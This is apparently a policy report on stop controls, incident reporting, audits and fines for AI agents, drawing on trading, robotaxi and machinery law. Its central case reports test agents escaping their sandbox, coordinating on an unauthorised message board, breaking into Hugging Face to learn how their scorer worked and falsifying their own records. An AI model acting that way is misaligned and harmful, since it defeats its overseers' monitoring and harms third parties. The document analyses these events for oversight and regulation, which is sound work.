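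A willing deployer can stop its own agent even if the model's weights are published. If the invoice agent ran on a downloaded model on the company's own server, the clerk could halt it without asking a developer or affecting any other customer. Stopping an agent is harder when the deployer does not want to stop it or when the agent moves between machines. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

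One proposal would stop copies of an AI system through the chips they run on. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid authorisation, which could be withheld. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to resist sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Changing chip designs could take years, according to The Indian Express (2026), and older chips without the mechanism would keep working in the meantime.

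### Whether stop controls are practical

The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. It says that AI systems run in many data centres with backup systems, that an abrupt halt could harm other infrastructure, and that hackers could seize the switch. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today".

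These are strong objections to a single switch for all AI, but much weaker ones to stopping one agent or one developer's service. Rebholz himself recommends that companies control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's agents.

The attack on Hugging Face supports his advice. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by pausing its own test. The claim deserves some caution, since OpenAI was assessing its own monitoring, already knowing what the monitoring should have found.

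Perez also had two language models from different developers independently classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, the usual obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms was that nobody had clear authority to intervene, while for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly a lack of technical means.

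The sceptics can fairly cite the result for agents, but a control may be possible even if nobody has built it. The 80% figure probably also understates how well stops work, because systems stopped before they do harm are less likely to appear in a database of harm.

On balance, it makes sense to require a working stop control from any developer that serves its own model. The control would contain an incident whenever the agent depends on the developer's service and cannot easily switch to another, as is the case for many business agents. It would do little against a hostile group with a downloaded model, so a law that relied on it for that purpose would give false reassurance.

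Many companies have not tested whether they could stop even their own agents. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from alarming figures. Testing a shutdown takes little effort, though. The invoice company could give its agent a dozen test invoices during a quiet period, have the clerk halt it halfway through, and compare the ledger with the bank's test records. It should then restart the agent and check that nobody gets paid twice.

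## Stop duties already in force in trading, vehicles and machinery

Firms that trade by algorithm, operators of driverless taxis and makers of industrial machines already have legal duties to provide for a safe stop, and public authorities enforce these duties. The record is mixed, but it includes actual failures and stop orders, and so far there have been very few of either involving AI agents.

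### Cancelling orders on a stock exchange

A trading algorithm works much like the invoice agent, except that it sends orders within fractions of a second. Article 12 of the EU's rules, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. This control, which the article calls "kill functionality", cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, describes effective kill functionality as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

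Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a trading venue must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example when the member is technically unable to do so or after a regulator has suspended the member. A regulator's suspension can therefore take effect even if the firm has lost control of its software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that give clients direct access to a market to monitor those clients' orders and be able to block or cancel some of them automatically. Alongside the kill function in Article 12, it sets rules on controlled deployment, stress testing and an annual self-assessment.

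The 2010 US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Such limits should work even if nobody notices a problem, unlike a kill function, which somebody must decide to use.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

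Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying these findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so when customer orders with that setting reached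 the eighth server, the old function started. Because the counter had been moved, the function kept buying and selling long after the orders were complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading.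 They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started the old function on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits. If the router had accumulated its $6.65 billion of unwanted positions at a steady rate, a working $2 million limit would have stopped it in about one second.

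Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably added little to the firm's motivation to prevent another failure. Penalties matter more where the harm falls on other people, such as when a hiring system rejects the wrong applicants.

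The rule had applied to Knight for a year before the failure. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on leftover test data, and it fixed only that fault. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. A duty that a company can satisfy by listing its controls gives little protection, and human oversight under the AI Act could easily become such a duty.

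### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), Cruise showed a video that ended at the first stop and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise denied withholding any video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023).

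On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for testing and one for carrying the public. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. Requesting a hearing would not delay the order. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended testing permit.

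The stop was quick. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise heard of the decision at 10:30 a.m. and said it would halt all its driverless operations in the city. It initially planned to continue in Texas, Arizona and Florida, but later suspended driverless operations nationwide (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*). The decision took longer, coming 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. The DMV could have acted much sooner if it had received that video on the first day.

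Penalties took longer still. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, because two of its crash reports had also left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay another $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

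### Powers over driverless cars today

California rewrote its rules in April 2026. A company must now test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to carry the public, and must submit a structured argument that they are safe (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives higher figures for trucks). Since July, police have also been able to issue a formal notice when they see a driverless car break traffic law, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. The text of the California DMV regulations provides several ways to stop or restrict cars, at very different speeds:

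| Who acts | What they can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Local emergency officials | Declare an area closed to driverless cars, such as the streets around a fire | The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| The company's remote staff, at the request of emergency officials | Immobilise a single car or have it moved | Officials must be able to reach them within 30 seconds |
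| The DMV, if there is an "imminent hazard" | Limit the number of cars, the roads or the hours, or require a person in each car | Immediately |
| The DMV, on listed grounds such as misrepresented safety information | Suspend or revoke the permit | Immediately |
| The DMV, on other grounds such as an unanswered request for information | Suspend, revoke or restrict the permit | After 30 days' notice |

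In November 2026, the DMV used its power over imminent hazards against Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from all freeways in the state. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority there. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and no cars collided.

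The DMV acted in six days this time, without waiting for an injury, probably in part because it could bar Waymo from freeways without shutting down the whole service. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis, more than 1,000 of them in Los Angeles alone, continue to run on ordinary streets. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, taking all its cars off the road might have caused more injuries than it prevented, so a regulator whose only option was a full shutdown would have good reason to hesitate.

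The case also exposes a weakness of recalls. NHTSA does not issue permits for driverless taxis; manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA investigates defects afterwards and can order a recall, which for a software fault usually means an update. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles that might drive into closed lanes at highway speed (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). The recall report listed more than a dozen such incidents, and Waymo resumed the rides later in the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo must prove to the DMV that its next fix works before it can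 return to the freeways.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself only if a named company is answerable for how it drives. The Act also provides for licensed operators when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and issue compliance notices and fines. The main scheme is not yet in operation, and the government has been aiming to start it in the second half of 2027.

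### Emergency stops on machines

A Cruise spokeswoman said the car had tried to pull over "to avoid further safety issues", but it dragged the pedestrian as it did so. Moving out of traffic after a collision is normally sensible, and California's rules call for manufacturers to plan for it where practicable.

Machine designers have faced this problem for decades. EU machinery law requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. If a crane is carrying a steel plate with an electromagnet, for example, cutting all power would drop the plate on anyone underneath, so the crane has to stop moving while the magnet stays on. Engineering standards therefore allow an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to keep it on until the machine has stopped. Revoking the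 invoice agent's access to the bank first and to the ledger a minute later works like the second kind of stop.

Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. It may only allow someone to restart it with a separate command. The law also requires the emergency stop to back up guards and other protection without replacing them. A company that removed its AI agent's spending limits because it had installed a stop button would make the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

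Most manufacturers do not need a licence and assess their own machines, often against published standards. Authorities can order unsafe models off the market. Workplace inspectors can act faster. In Britain, an inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can prohibit an activity immediately, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the prohibition.

### Human judgement without an outside enforcer

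A Pentagon directive, last revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, but they belong to the same department that wants the weapons. No independent regulator can suspend a weapon or fine the Pentagon for allowing too little human judgment, and the department can rewrite the duty itself. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered it to update the policy within 90 days (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That deadline passed by the end of September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. The memorandum's broader purpose was to speed up the military's adoption of AI, which makes a stricter duty seem unlikely.

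### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Four conditions help authorities enforce stop duties in these industries. General-purpose agents meet them only in part:

| Condition | Trading | Driverless taxis in California | Machinery | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A licence to lose | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No |
| A known operator | Yes, for every order | Yes, the permit holder | Yes, the employer on the site | Usually for a company's own agents, often not for agents that attack from outside |
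| Standard tests | Stress tests and annual reviews | Test mileage and a safety case | Published standards for the stop itself | Only drafts and voluntary methods |
| An authority able to act in hours | Yes, and the exchange can cancel orders | Yes | Yes, workplace inspectors | Only where some other law happens to apply |

A licence is useful mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Waymo's cars stay off the freeways until the company persuades the DMV that its next software version is safe, and the DMV did not have to prove to a court that the new version would be dangerous. Without a licence, an authority needs another legal basis for stopping an agent, and the developer can contest whether it applies. Machinery law suggests that a licence is not essential, but an inspector can walk up to a machine and see who is using it, which may not be possible with an AI agent.

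Finding an agent's operator can be much harder. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, whereas a trading firm must be able to name the algorithm and client behind each order. Lawmakers could copy that rule by requiring every payment or message from an agent to carry an identifier for the agent and its deployer. This would help trace agents run by careless companies, but criminals running a downloaded model would leave the identifier out. Banks and other services could then refuse requests without one.

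Standard tests are lacking partly because nobody can list every situation that a general-purpose agent for "any office task" will meet. The DMV can ask Waymo to show that its cars recognise construction zones because everyone knows what a taxi is for. Stop controls are easier to test than general behaviour, because a few questions apply to almost any agent: whether it halts within a set time, whether it leaves a task half done and whether it stays halted. A standard for stop controls could therefore come well before one for agents' behaviour.

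Knight lost $460 million too quickly for even an authority that acts within hours to have stopped it. The DMV's orders against Cruise and Waymo prevented further incidents, but only after a fault had appeared. Preventing the first incident requires limits on an agent that work automatically, preferably including some that its deployer does not control. A stock exchange, for example, can cancel a firm's orders when the firm cannot. The invoice company's bank could similarly hold an agent's outgoing payments, and a law could require it to do so whenever they exceed a limit agreed in advance or a regulator orders it.

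## Incident reports, logs and inspections

A regulator must know that something is wrong before it can order a bank to hold an agent's payments. Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster all weekend. Every payment is in the log, but nobody reads the log until the clerk arrives on Monday. She tells the finance director, who calls the bank and the police. Neither the clerk nor the director calls an AI regulator, because the agent is not high-risk and no AI law requires a report. If forty other companies lose money to the same trick that weekend, each knows only about its own loss.

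Information about an agent can be lost at any point on this route. Perhaps nobody reads the log, or the person who reads it doesn't realise what it means. The people in charge may never hear of the problem, or may have no duty to tell anyone outside the organisation. Before the attack on Hugging Face, most of these failures were inside OpenAI.

### What OpenAI knew and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI's technical report describes the oversight the company meant to have in place. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and a security tool monitored the research systems for suspicious activity. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its products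 to measure the models' full abilities. It also had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly on internal coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the software that would score them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

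| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | The security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the test and a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | The responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator access to an internal service, and take it offline | Leaders of incident response, but they do not grasp the importance of the message board |
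| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access | Hugging Face, but not who is responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, and responders start stopping the tests five and a half hours later | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face yet |
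| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link, tells Hugging Face and begins containment | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

The security tool worked as intended on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. By 5 July, two groups of staff had found a message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand what it meant. They fixed the service and let the tests resume. A more detailed log would not have helped much, because colleagues already had the information the leaders lacked. OpenAI is now writing rules on which warning signs staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

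OpenAI quickly disclosed its role, one day after finding the link, but containment took longer. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI found the link, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

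### The Medicare portal

The second case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took much longer to reach the government concerned:

- **18 June 2026:** an AI agent accesses a Medicare portal.
- **August:** the access comes to light.
- **10 September:** the Australian government receives notice.

Of the 84 days the government waited, at least 44 passed before the incident was discovered and between 10 and 40 passed afterward, depending on the day of discovery in August. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period, because it normally runs from when a company becomes aware of the incident. Shortening the first period requires better monitoring.

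Such delays can destroy evidence. If an agency deletes detailed access records after 60 days, for example, its records for 18 June disappear in mid-August. It then has to rely on the developer's account of what the agent did.

### Who has to report what

Five reporting duties could apply to incidents like these. The state laws cover "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

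| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
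| AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the Code of Practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
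| New York RAISE Act | The developer of a frontier model | The same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer of a frontier model | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state emergency agency and the attorney general; in urgent cases, a suitable public safety authority |

Only SB 53 and the duty for general-purpose models applied in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Article 73 will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

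Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

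### Whether the duties would have caught the two cases

Article 73 would not have covered the Hugging Face attack even if it had been in effect. ExploitGym agents are not high-risk systems, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market and took part, so the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would arguably have required a report by 25 July. But the research model did most of the damage, and the Act's exception for research before release may well cover it. If OpenAI had tested only that model, it might not have had to report anything to the AI Office.

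Under the three state laws, the attack had to be reported only if it was the fourth kind of incident. Arnold and Llerena consider each of its conditions arguable and the last the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. California's officials agreed that no report was due. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

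KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a further reason, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking of an assigned target.

Snow's answer was defensible at the time but looks weaker after METR's report of 26 August. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified parts of those records to test ways of fooling the automated scorer. That is at least close to deceiving the developer that runs the scorer. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is still open to argument whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. However, the 15 days from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July ended on 4 August, three weeks before anyone published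 the evidence.

The state laws probably wouldn't have required a report of the Medicare case either, unless the access injured someone or the agent had deceived its developer in a way that met the other conditions. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois apply only to reportable events. Article 73 would not have applied to access to an Australian portal outside the EU market. The Code could have applied if the model was on the EU market and the breach was serious. The developer would then have had to report by 5 September, even if it discovered the breach only on 31 August.

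That report would have gone to EU authorities in Brussels rather than to the Australian government. None of the five duties requires a developer to notify the organisation whose system its agent entered. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets EU authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, but this sharing is optional. A direct duty to warn the victim would be simpler, and it would have given the Australian government a reason to check its records while it still had them.

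### The high bar in SB 53

The main criticism of SB 53 is that its reporting trigger for deceptive models is circular. A developer has to report only once it can tell that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, and Arnold and Llerena argue that nobody can judge this without the facts a report is meant to produce. The harm-based categories have the opposite weakness, because they cover events the state would hardly need a report to discover, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

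Even a required report would contain little beyond the date and a short summary. The developer would not have to explain how it detected the incident, how long containment took or whether staff had ignored earlier signs, the last of which turned out to be the important question in OpenAI's case.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This concern is fair, because a developer that runs tens of thousands of test agents will see many of them try something forbidden, and reports of failed attempts could overwhelm a state office with a small staff. But agents break into another company's servers much less often, and a law could make that the threshold for reporting.

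Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an event on how much outsiders could learn from it about risk. Examples include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in cyber or biology, and security failures. To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the emergency. Less urgent events could go into periodic, anonymised reports. They also want agencies to have a narrow power to revise the list of reportable events, since nobody can predict which incidents will matter in two years.

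OpenAI now supports some tightening of SB 53, the California AI law it once opposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty either. In November, a panel appointed by California's governor recommended that the state widen the duty and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Widening the duty matters more, because a shorter deadline under the old definition would still have produced no report on Hugging Face.

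### Logs that an agent can alter

An incident report depends on the records behind it. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system operates. The developer and the deployer must each keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The logging duty will not cover the invoice agent or most of a developer's internal tests. SB 53 has no general logging duty.

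Article 12 also does not expressly require a developer to store logs where the agent cannot reach them. The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for adding this requirement. METR found at least 96 records in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better-disguised ones. Most records also lacked a small part of what the agent had done. The invoice company therefore has another reason to keep its log on a separate computer and check it against the bank statement.

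Retained logs can be too long for people to read in full. METR worked with about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If each record had been only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per record and 65,000 hours for all of them. METR's three investigators had six days and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of computing on it.

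METR acknowledges that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could in principle have lied. A regulator that demands logs needs the tools and staff to analyse them, preferably including a model from a different developer.

### Demanding documents and inspecting systems

EU authorities can investigate without waiting for an incident report. For a high-risk system, national market surveillance authorities can demand documentation and training data, inspect premises without notice and, if other checks prove insufficient, obtain the source code. The European Commission can request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. They do not resolve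 the difficulty of overseeing a research model that never reaches the market.

California relies more on what developers choose to write down. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The default is every three months, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to assessments can encourage a company to do fewer or weaker ones unless the law sets a minimum. Some states also restrict what their agencies may do with these summaries, so an emergency office could receive a warning about national security and be unable to pass it on.

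Checking whether a developer complies is harder still. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 offers no systematic way to do it. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general's investigation of OpenAI suggests that direct questions work better than the reporting duty. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public.

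Inspectors also need access to models and staff, as well as documents. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. At OpenAI, METR got the records and spoke to nine researchers, but it could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. This was a sensible safety precaution, but it removed the best way to find out how the model would behave in a similar situation. An authority could allow controlled access to such a model in a secure facility, as investigators do with other dangerous evidence.

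### Auditors and the companies they depend on

Few public bodies have the expertise for such work, so several states are turning to outside auditors. In September 2026, California adopted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry and standards for AI auditors. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the governor then ordered officials to speed up both. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), so a developer with something to hide can decline.

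Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft says that from 2028 large developers must have a yearly audit by an auditor with no financial interest in them. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state.

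An annual audit is too slow to stop a three-day attack, but it could find the conditions that allow one. An auditor who examined how OpenAI handled its May and June warnings might have asked why nobody had told the incident response leaders about them. The value of an audit depends on whether the auditor feels free to ask such questions.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. Such pressure can arise even when the auditor charges no fee. METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation apart from the free computing, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how it had investigated the incident, so METR did not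 examine why staff let the tests continue on 27 June. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The Illinois ban on financial interests only partly protects auditors' independence, because the developer still chooses and hires the auditor, who will want the contract again next year. The governor's panel therefore suggested that California license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider having the state assign auditors to companies.

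It is better for the state to assign auditors than for developers to choose them, because an auditor could then write a harsh report without losing its next job. But few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and some of their staff have worked for the developers or hope to. Officials might also choose badly, or favour an auditor that never causes political trouble.

Assignment would also leave METR's main difficulty in place, because METR depended on OpenAI for access, not for money. OpenAI chose a period that began on 26 June, a month after one of its teams first saw the message board. To fix this, the state would have to give its auditor a legal right to choose the dates, obtain the records and interview the staff.

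## Penalties in force and proposed

A legal right to records is worth little if a developer can refuse to hand them over at no cost. The usual cost is a fine. Six sets of rules provide for fines that could follow when a company fails to oversee an AI system:

| Rule | Who pays | Highest fine | Who acts | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities | December 2027 for most oversight duties |
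| AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, for breaches of Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the decision | €20 million or 4% of turnover | National data protection authorities | May 2018 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, in court | January 2026 |
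| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The attorney general, in court | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The attorney general, in court | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Under the EU rules, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which Article 99 sets it at the lower.

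SB 53 defines a "large" frontier developer as one with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a frontier model, hide a critical safety incident and owe no fine under SB 53.

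### Fines for poor oversight and fines for poor paperwork

The 3% ceiling on fines in Article 99 of the AI Act applies to breaches of the deployer's oversight duties in Article 26. It also applies to breaches of Article 14, through the developer's general duty to build compliant high-risk systems. If the bank made a loan officer its overseer but forbade her to depart from the score, an authority could fine it for that alone from December 2027, without finding an applicant who lost a loan as a result. If the bank's turnover were €2 billion, the ceiling would be €60 million. If the invoice company had a turnover of €8 million and used its agent on job applicants without a competent overseer, the ceiling would be €240,000.

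The AI Act sets no fine, in Article 99 or elsewhere, for neglecting the duty to promote AI literacy or for a provider's failure to report a serious incident under Article 73. Member states can add fines for both in national law. They also decide whether their public bodies can be fined, so in some countries a benefits office that ignores Article 26 may face at most an order to comply.

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model if the provider breaches its duties intentionally or negligently, withholds documents, or refuses access to the model. For the most capable models, those duties include assessing and reducing the risk of loss of control. The Commission could therefore use this power to fine a developer that failed to control its own model, but not a company whose employee failed to monitor an agent built on that model.

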